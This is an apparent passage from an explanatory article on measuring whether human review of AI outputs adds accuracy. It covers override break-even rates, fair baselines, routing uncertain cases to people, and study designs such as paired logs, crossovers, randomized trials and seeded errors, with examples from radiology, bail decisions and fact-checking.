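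p > cost of the error the override might make / (that cost + cost of the error it might fix)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides break even when half of them are right. If one kind is more harmful, overrides can reduce total harm even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a missed disease causes 9 units of harm and a false alarm causes 1. A reviewer changes 100 outputs from "no disease" to "disease" and is right about 20 of them. The reviewed system gets 60 fewer cases right than the system alone, but it avoids 180 units of harm from missed diseases and adds only 80 from false alarms.

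Officers using the Ontario risk tool mostly overrode it to raise risk ratings, perhaps partly because they thought underestimating a dangerous person was much worse than supervising a harmless one. An officer who believes this should raise ratings on fairly weak evidence and expect to be wrong often. The same pattern would appear if officers overestimated risk. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to state how bad each kind of error is before looking at the results, since almost any set of overrides looks sensible under some weighting chosen afterwards.

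Checking also takes time, so it is worthwhile only when errors are common enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. With those values, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the break-even point. The test did not involve people, who may weigh time against errors less precisely and seldom know the error rate. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who stops checking a very reliable system may be responding sensibly to how the organization weighs checking time against missed errors.

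### Human and AI mistakes on 3,957 safety questions

A reviewer can improve accuracy only on items that the system gets wrong and a person can get right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how common such items are in tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions such as whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Each item received three judgements without AI help and three with each of two forms of AI help. They counted the most common answer in each set of three as the human answer, so the results describe groups of three rather than single reviewers.

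Without help, the humans were right on 62.5% of items and the AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. The humans and the AI often got different items wrong.

| Share of all items | Humans right | Humans wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Replacing every AI answer with the human one would correct the AI on 12.7% of items but replace a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, a net loss of 2.8 percentage points. Always choosing the right answer when either side had it would raise accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but that requires knowing when to prefer the human. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this choice using signals such as how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and method, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two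 sources, even though they picked the best-performing selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

One form of AI help gave raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, which masked a large drop on the items that Sonnet got wrong when answering by itself. Accuracy on those items fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy on the items that Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points. The share of all items on which humans could correct the AI therefore shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which would lower the perfect selector's score from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

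Offering alternatives did little to stop people following the AI. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In the other form of help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions and answered many of them. This similarly raised overall human accuracy, to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

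Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The AI they scored also differed from the one that helped the raters. On two of the datasets, the scored AI could search the web and the assistant couldn't, so the assistant may not have misled anyone on some of the "AI wrong" items.

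The unassisted raters never saw an AI answer, so their answers aren't overrides of a deployed decision either. The 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors on which people working separately were right, not a catch rate. A reviewer who had seen Sonnet's answers might have accepted many of those errors, or kept some of Sonnet's correct answers where the unassisted raters were wrong.

The net effect also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On one set of household-robot tasks, unassisted humans refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that the humans accepted. On the safe instructions, Sonnet was right and the humans wrong 15 times, and the reverse happened once. If carrying out an unsafe instruction is much worse than refusing a safe one, human judgment was more valuable on these tasks than the error counts suggest. With Sonnet's candidate answers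 available, human accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

Shi and colleagues also chose their datasets to leave room for improvement, keeping only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. With an AI that is right 65.3% of the time, the catch rate needs to be only about 1.9 times the false-override rate. The unassisted humans were right on 36.7% of the AI's errors and wrong on about 23.7% of its correct answers, a ratio of roughly 1.5, which is still too low.

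## Choosing a fair system-alone baseline

The accuracy of the system alone depends on choices that researchers make, such as how strict they make the system and what information they give it. A poor choice can make the same reviewers look helpful or harmful. A fair baseline should also reflect what the organization could have achieved without reviewers, or by using their time differently.

### Matching the cut-off

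Raising the cut-off on a diagnostic AI's score produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Reviewers who dismiss many of the system's warnings have the same effect. If their decisions are more accurate than the system's, they may have had information that the system lacked, or they may only have achieved what a higher cut-off would have achieved without reviewers.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that checks ordinary X-rays for intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next. Ultrasound detects the condition very reliably, but many hospitals can't offer it at all hours, so the AI is meant to pick out the children who need an ultrasound. Three radiologists, two of them trainees, read X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition.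 Six months later, they read the same X-rays again with the AI's help.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists without AI | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The AI alone missed 9 of the 49 sick children and raised false alarms for 20 of the 109 healthy ones. With the AI's help, the average radiologist missed about 26 sick children, or about 17 more than the AI alone, and raised about 8 false alarms, or about 12 fewer.

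Whether that counts as a gain in accuracy depends on how common the condition is. Specificity was 11.3 percentage points higher than the AI's and sensitivity was 34.1 points lower, so:

added value of review = 11.3 × (1 − prevalence) − 34.1 × prevalence

The change in accuracy from review is zero when prevalence is 11.3 / 45.4, or about 25%. If 10% of the children had the condition, review would raise accuracy from 81.7% to 88.5%. If 40% had it, review would lower accuracy to 74.8%. In the study, where 31% had it, the assisted radiologists were about 2.7 points less accurate than the AI. Even the gain at 10% means little, because declaring every child healthy would be 90% accurate.

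A fairer test would raise the AI's cut-off until its specificity was also 93.0% and then compare the sensitivities. Reviewers add information only if their sensitivity and specificity put them above the AI's ROC curve. Researchers who have the AI's scores can check this directly, and others can make a rough estimate from its AUC of 0.862. If the scores of sick and healthy children follow two bell curves of equal width, the AI would have a sensitivity of about 53% at a specificity of 93%. The assisted radiologists' 47.6% is slightly worse, though a gap of five points is only two or three children. So with a higher cut-off, the AI alone could probably have done at least as well as the radiologists did with its help.

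If a system gives only yes-or-no outputs, researchers can still compare reviewers with someone who dismisses its warnings at random. The AI flagged 18.3% of the healthy children. Dismissing warnings at random until 7% of the healthy children were still flagged would leave a sensitivity of about 31%. The radiologists did better than that, so they chose which warnings to dismiss better than chance, but this is a much easier test than beating a stricter AI.

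Human readers clearly improved on the AI's accuracy in a study of stroke scans. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, gave five readers 250 brain scans, 170 of which showed strokes. Most of these strokes were small or very recent and therefore hard to see. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1% but a specificity of only 50.0%. Readers with the AI's help had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 84.0%, which raised accuracy on these scans from the AI's 80.0% to about 88.5%. Without the AI, the readers' accuracy was about 79%, so the readers and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone.

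The readers dismissed most of the false alarms while keeping nearly all the real strokes. A stricter cut-off is unlikely to explain this. On the same bell-curve assumption, with a cut-off strict enough to reach 84% specificity, the AI would have found only about 72% of the strokes. Many of the false alarms came from normal brain structures that look bright on this kind of scan, and a trained reader may well learn to recognize those.

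Even here, measuring accuracy alone could have hidden the readers' contribution. With these rates, review raises accuracy only if fewer than about 91% of patients have had a stroke. In the hospital's full group of 3,986 patients, 90.9% had, so review would add almost nothing to accuracy there, even though the readers were plainly better than the AI at telling strokes from false alarms.

There are reasons to be careful with the result. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software. The researchers also picked the scans so that the AI would perform about as well on them as on the full group, but the scans were much harder than usual for people. The hospital's original radiology reports had found 98.4% of the strokes in the full group but only 80.1% of those in the selected scans. This selection makes the AI look better relative to unaided readers than it would on ordinary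 scans, though it probably doesn't exaggerate what readers add to the AI.

### Giving the system the same information

In a *Nature Medicine* trial, 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to work through medical cases. The researchers gave the models the full text of each case when testing them alone, but participants had to describe the case to the chatbot themselves. The trial did not test review, so the difference between the two results does not show the effect of adding a person to the system.

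Measuring the added value of review means comparing people's decisions with the outputs they saw. In this trial, the chatbot's answer depended on what the participant told it, so it could differ from the model's answer to the full text of the case. Suppose a case describes a headache and a stiff neck, but the participant mentions only the headache. The chatbot suggests a migraine and the participant agrees. The model alone may have got this case right, while the participant got it wrong without overriding the chatbot.

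The difference between the two results therefore has two parts. Let A(full) be the model's accuracy when it receives the full text, and A(chat) the accuracy of the answers it gives people in conversation:

R − A(full) = (R − A(chat)) + (A(chat) − A(full))

The first part is the value that review adds. The second is the effect of giving the model a person's description instead of the full text. If people describe cases poorly, the total can be sharply negative even when they improve on the model's answers. The total matters to anyone deciding whether the public should consult chatbots about symptoms. A hospital whose software reads the patient's record directly needs only the first part.

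Reviewers can still have information that the system lacks. A bail judge may have an officer's note that the algorithm never sees, and using it is much of the reason to have a judge. Jeong and colleagues' readers weren't told about symptoms or when they began, which doctors would normally know, so the study may understate what a doctor can add at work. But if an organization could easily give the system the same information, it should try that before crediting the gain to human judgement. For example, if a reviewer corrects errors by looking things up online, giving the system a search engine might produce the same gain.

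### Accepting every answer

Any method of checking has to be more accurate than accepting every output. This comparison is especially important in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, because those people have good reason to defer to the system.

Some experiments make deference look worse than it would be in practice. They have a model argue for a wrong answer half the time, so someone who always agrees with it scores only 50%. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but someone who always agreed with a deployed system that is right 90% of the time would score 90%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers should compare their methods with what people do when they see the answer the model actually prefers.

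Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people conversing with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning, such as cross-examining the model, helped. Recchia and colleagues found little sign of this in the conversations about MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was highest when people sent the model no messages, and people sent more messages on average when they ended up with the wrong answer (5.6) than when they ended up with the right one (4.5).

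A person and a model can be more accurate together than either is alone if the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives 40% accuracy. A model is right 70% of the time, equally often on the questions the person knows and on the rest. Together they get 20% + 0.7 × 80%, or 76%, even though the person never checks the model's answers. If the model improves to 95%, the combination reaches 96%, so the person adds only one point. If the person is then wrong on a tenth of the questions they think they know, the combination falls to 94%, one point below the model alone.

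The gain with the weaker model is real and useful to an organization using that model, but it isn't evidence that people can spot a model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The reanalysis also doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have sent more messages when the questions were harder. On a second task, questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy.

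Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They talked to a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, a statistically significant difference. A second group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone or from the first group.

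The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives enough detail to work out override rates. The researchers chose four questions for each person so that the model was wrong on exactly one, for a total of 192 model errors. People corrected 72 of these, or 37.5%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have replaced the model's right answers with wrong ones about 18% of the time. When a system is right three times out of four, reviewers improve accuracy only if they are more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one with a wrong one, and these people were only about twice as likely.

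The 37.5% catch rate probably overstates how often participants corrected the model. The researchers had recorded the model's answers in advance, and in 20 of the 72 cases where the recorded answer was wrong, the model gave the right answer when the participant talked to it. Those participants may simply have accepted what they were told. Without these cases, the catch rate would be about 27%. The model may also have given participants wrong answers to questions it had earlier got right, which would make them look worse than they were. Researchers can avoid both problems by scoring the exact output each person saw.

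People who read arguments for both answers did better on questions where the model was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall, which would make them miss some of its correct answers. So the arguments may have made people more sceptical without making them much better at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had far more time and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Each answered 48 questions, using answers from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and ended up about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer.

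Participants' research tended to make them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when you don't know the field well enough to recognize a contradiction. The experiments tested only simple methods with non-experts, and expert reviewers might do much better. With a newer model, simply accepting its answers could be harder to beat, or easier if its remaining errors were obvious.

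### Using people's time differently

Even if the system is more accurate with reviewers than alone, the same reviewers might improve accuracy more if they were used differently. An organization with 100 hours of reviewers' time could have them review every case, review only the cases that are hard for the system, or judge cases without seeing the system's answer.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several of these options in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o (a leading model in mid-2024), estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of statements with an adjusted probability of 0.8 were true.

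Following the AI is then right with probability x if it leans towards "true" and 1 − x if it leans towards "false". Let V(x) be how often people are right when they see the probability x. The rule for routing, or sending only some cases to people, is to ask a person if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement they judged. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. But when the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI could do no better than 50%. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. People and the AI were about equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy was to send people only the statements with probabilities between those two values.

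In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five arrangements, including these four. The times are averages over all statements, with zero for any statement that no person saw.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People judge every statement without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
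| People judge uncertain statements and see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| People judge uncertain statements without seeing it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Having people review everything was slightly less accurate than using the AI alone, while routing was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half the time of full review. Researchers who tested only full review could have concluded that people couldn't improve the AI's accuracy. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no clear difference, which makes sense because a probability near 0.5 gives them very little information.

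It helps that the researchers set the cut-offs with one group of people and tested them with another. But participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so part of the participants' advantage may have come from better information. A 2026 revision of the paper estimates the results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers based this estimate on how people behaved in the earlier experiment and didn't run a new one.

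Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gain with a more accurate AI in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had an AI use a search engine to check each of 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence, which is a useful way to get a score from a system that normally gives only an answer.

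The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people working without it were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers then used the human vote only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Using the human vote there added about 30 correct answers, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

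When people also saw the web evidence that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, the figure rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning worked less well, because people followed the verdict when it was wrong. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, routing reached 90.3% with no assistance, and the evidence no longer helped.

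Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because it worked about as well as any on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones, although they found a gain across a range of cut-offs. They also used several people per sentence, which is more than most organizations would pay for. In another round, individuals working unaided were right on about 69% of the uncertain sentences. That is still more accurate than the AI, but it would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.3 points.

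Like any form of referral, routing doesn't correct errors in the cases left to the AI. Only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 uncertain sentences. Routing also depends on a confidence score that identifies the cases where people do better, and Shi and colleagues' automated choices between human and AI answers failed to identify those cases.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from people, as in the tie-breaking method from *Beyond AI advice*, where a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. Across the paper's ten datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 points.

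That comparison doesn't show whether tie-breaking beats the AI alone. With two possible answers, the method overturns the AI only when both people independently disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated to each other's and to the AI's, the catch rate is h² and the false-override rate is (1 − h)². Putting these into the break-even condition from the previous section, tie-breaking beats an AI with accuracy A if

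h² / (1 − h)² > A / (1 − A)

People who are right 75% of the time can therefore improve on any AI that is less than 90% accurate, even if the AI is much more accurate than each of them. People who are barely better than chance can't help a good AI. In one of the ten datasets, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives about 69% for tie-breaking, far below the AI alone.

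The formula is too optimistic when people and AI find the same cases hard, as they often did in these datasets. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. Overall, tie-breaking narrowed the gap in datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and widened their lead where they did better.

The researchers also simulated tie-breaking instead of running it live. They took judgements that people had already made without AI and worked out what every possible pair would have decided. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which judgement was the AI's.

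The method needs a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advice method used one person for every case. Part of the advantage over the advice method may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping people's judgements separate from the AI's. A comparison with equal effort would give the advice method a second person on the same share of cases.

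## Study designs for comparing the two on the same cases

The simplest way to compare a reviewed system with the system alone is to record, for every case, the system's own answer and the final decision after review. The system can answer every case, including those where a person later changes its answer, so both sides of the comparison use the same cases and the study doesn't need a control group.

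### The paired log

The basic protocol starts with a set of cases that nobody picked by hand, such as every case that reaches review in a given month. It then has five steps.

1. Fix the version of the system, along with its settings and cut-off, until the study ends.
2. Store each output before anyone sees it.
3. Record the final decision that takes effect after review.
4. Get a reference answer from someone who knows neither the output nor the final decision.
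5. Score the output and the final decision against the reference answer, and compare them case by case.

The first two steps matter because systems change. If a supplier updates the software halfway through the study, the log mixes two systems with different error rates. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on checking AI systems in public services, calls for pinned model versions, which stay the same until the user changes them, and for repeat runs with nothing changed. Running a system again later can't replace storing its outputs, because a language model can give a different answer the second time, as one did for some of Recchia and colleagues' participants.

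The fourth step guards against bias in the reference answers. If the experts who set these answers can see the system's outputs, they may lean towards them. The system would then look more accurate than it is, and some overrides that corrected its errors would count as mistakes.

A study of rib fractures shows why the last step should be done case by case. In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025) used scans from 243 consecutive patients with chest injuries and named the exact version of the software. They report results for the AI alone and for radiologists using it, but they compared each only with ordinary double reading, in which a second radiologist checks the first one's report. Adding up the published counts shows that the AI alone and the assisted radiologists were each right about 232 patients, but the assisted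 radiologists raised three fewer false alarms and missed three more patients with fractures.

This tie may not be exact. Both sets of counts cover the same 243 patients, but the counts for the AI alone include 186 patients with fractures, while those for the assisted radiologists include 188. At least two patients must therefore have different reference answers in the two sets, and correcting them could move the AI's total by up to two patients in either direction. Storing one reference answer per patient would prevent this discrepancy.

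The result also depends on what counts as a case. When scored by rib instead of by patient, the assisted radiologists were correct on 5,608 of 5,804 ribs and the AI was correct on 5,576, so review added roughly half a percentage point to accuracy. Researchers should choose the unit before they see the results.

Only overrides can change accuracy, so a study that measures just the added value of review can save a lot of work by getting reference answers only for the overridden cases. If reviewers override 60 of 1,000 outputs, and experts judge 35 of the overrides corrective and 20 harmful, review added 1.5 percentage points, whatever the right answers to the other 940 cases were. The experts should still get some cases without an override, or they will know that every case was a disagreement. Calculating the catch rate and the false-override rate also requires reference answers for the remaining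 cases, or for a random sample of them.

The log doesn't show why a decision matched the output, because a reviewer who studied the case and agreed leaves the same record as one who accepted the output without reading it. It also doesn't show what the person would have decided without the system, or what happened to the patient or defendant afterwards. In some settings, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Each of the more elaborate designs fills one or two of these gaps.

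### A first judgement before the output

The easiest addition to the log is the reviewer's own answer, recorded before they see the system's output and make the final decision. This gives the accuracy of unaided humans on the same cases, on the same day. It also separates reviewers who had already reached the system's answer from those who switched to it.

The main weakness of having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output is that committing to an answer may change their final decision. They may defend their first answer or think harder than usual. Their final decisions might then differ from those of ordinary reviewers, who see the output at once. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some reviewers to judge first and the rest to see the output first.

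In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI that became less accurate during the study. The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI's recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. They had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate in testing. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing it.

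With the AI's help, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Review therefore lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when the AI was 90% reliable, and raised it in the other three blocks. The size of those gains depended more on how inaccurate the AI had become than on the reviewers.

In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every right answer was a corrective override and the catch rate was 58%. The first block contained only one wrong recommendation. To reach 81% accuracy there, participants must have wrongly overridden more than 9% of the AI's correct answers if nobody caught the error, and about 21% if everybody did.

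Averaged over the four blocks, people who judged first were about as accurate as those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, they did worse, getting 52% right compared with 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. But each group had only 24 people, and the published averages and spreads suggest that the gap could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't support making reviewers commit first, and it provides only weak evidence that doing so is harmful.

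Participants' first judgements, made without the AI's help, are more informative than the comparison between groups. The accuracy of these judgements stayed about the same throughout, but assisted accuracy was lower from the second block onwards, so participants must have been replacing right answers with the AI's wrong ones. They also became less confident in their first judgements. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

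Afterwards, only 12.5% of people mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Anyone who had realized that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

These figures don't establish how experienced doctors would perform. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the participants, and nearly half of the sample had no professional experience, although Schlicker and colleagues found no sign that experience affected the results. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the decline. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, at least for the group that made first judgements, because those judgements stayed steady. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording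 as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. With only ten sounds per block, participants had little chance to notice a change. People using a hospital system that deteriorates over months would see more cases, but the decline would probably be much less obvious.

### Reading the same cases twice

In a crossover study, each person handles the same cases once with the system and once without it. A washout period of several weeks between the two readings gives people time to forget their earlier answers. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) had 12 radiologists read 314 mammograms in two sessions four weeks apart. The prostate study by Twilt and colleagues used the same gap.

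A crossover measures the benefit of assistance without making readers commit to an answer just before they see the AI's output. Measuring the added value of review requires only the assisted readings and the stored outputs, so for that purpose the unaided readings double the readers' work unnecessarily.

The order of the readings matters as much as whether readers remember the cases. In the best version of this design, as in the prostate study, readers have the AI's help for half of the cases in each session, so practice benefits both conditions equally. Lee and colleagues' radiologists always read the children's X-rays first without the AI and then with it, so any improvement from practice would count in the AI's favour. In Sun and colleagues' study, pairs of radiologists read the rib scans in 2019 and 2020, and the same junior radiologists read them again with the AI in 2024. The pairs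 found 69% of the patients with fractures, and the junior radiologists with the AI found 94%. Some of that improvement could come from about four more years of experience.

A radiologist who reads the same scan twice without AI will sometimes give two different answers, so the AI may not have caused a changed answer in a crossover study. Having readers repeat a few cases unaided would show how often answers change without the AI. A crossover also works only with stored cases, because a judge can't decide a real bail hearing twice.

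### Random assignment in live use

The most direct test of review in practice would randomly select half of the cases for a person to review before the system's output takes effect, and let the output stand without review in the other half.

If reference answers are available for every case, researchers learn little about accuracy from this trial that they couldn't learn from a paired log. The trial is also less precise, because its two halves contain different cases. Its advantage is that it measures consequences, by comparing what happens to people with and without review. Only that comparison would show whether review delays treatment, for example, or catches errors that would have made no difference to the patient.

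The main weakness of this design is that the system must sometimes decide alone, which the law or professional ethics may forbid. Where this is allowed, an organization could limit the trial to disagreements. Reviewers would judge every case, and a coin flip would decide whether to use their answer or the system's when the two differ. Agreements lead to the same decision either way, so leaving them out loses little information except about the effect of delay. But the organization would sometimes have to act on an answer that a qualified person has just rejected, which a hospital may find hard to accept.

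Researchers have often randomized something easier, such as whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. A scoring tool recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls it the first randomized field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions.

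Hiding the recommendation from the judge in randomly chosen cases shows how much it affects agreement, which can't be determined from the log alone. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the 943 cases where it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

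Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy when the judge saw the recommendation. They could also compare the judge with the tool alone, because the tool's recommendation exists for every case. Nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the difference between the judge and the tool. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool made more mistakes than the judge anywhere in that range, whether or not the judge had seen its recommendation.

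This seems to contradict the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The results may differ partly because Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, while the Dane County tool was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well counts as an error, so a stricter tool makes more of these errors. The judge may have had better information about the cases, or may simply have been more lenient.

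A trial like this also assumes that what a judge sees in one case doesn't influence their decision in the next. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may learn which facts raise them and apply the same reasoning when the score is hidden. To make the assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest in the data. Assigning each court or judge to a single condition would avoid much of the problem but require many more courts or judges.

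A much larger trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme compared radiologists using AI with standard double reading of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that among 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under double reading, while doing 44% less reading. The rate of cancers that developed between screening rounds was also no worse with AI, which a reading experiment on stored scans couldn't have tested. But neither group had the AI deciding alone, so the trial supports using AI in screening but doesn't show whether the radiologists made the AI more accurate.

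### Changing the output on purpose

AI systems tend to make errors on difficult cases. If reviewers do badly when the system is wrong, the wrong output may have misled them, or the case may have been hard for anyone. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning some reviewers to see a case with a correct output and others to see the same case with a wrong output.

In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in the standard categories that guide the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms and a deliberately wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

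| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The false-override rate was about 20% in all three groups. At these rates, with 30% of the suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would lower accuracy by about eight percentage points and the very experienced ones would raise it by about one. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, lists only five members in the very experienced group. Comparing the two columns isolates the effect of the suggestions only if the two sets of mammograms were equally hard to read.

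Having each person read the same scan both ways removes that worry. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so we can be more confident that the groups differ than by how much.

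The same approach can test changes to the review process. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, three of them with invented AI results. These results were wrong for 12 X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues varied how much explanation came with correct and incorrect suggestions.

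The main weakness of all these experiments is that researchers invent the errors and choose how often they appear, so the results may not show how people respond to a real system's mistakes. Those may be more plausible, or so strange that anyone would notice them. An invented error could also harm someone, so researchers can use this design only in the laboratory unless they have a reliable way to withdraw the error in time.

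### Seeded errors and airport baggage

Security officers at many airports search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never encounter. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-rays of a small percentage of bags. When an officer presses the button to report a threat, the system shows whether it added one. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. Under European rules, officers who miss too many of these images must retrain.

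There is no AI output to override here, so the hit rate isn't strictly a catch rate. But the same method would work for a reviewed AI system. An organization could plant known mistakes among the outputs, count how many the reviewers correct, and withdraw any they miss before those take effect. It would know the right answer to each planted case in advance, and it could measure the catch rate even if real errors were too rare to count.

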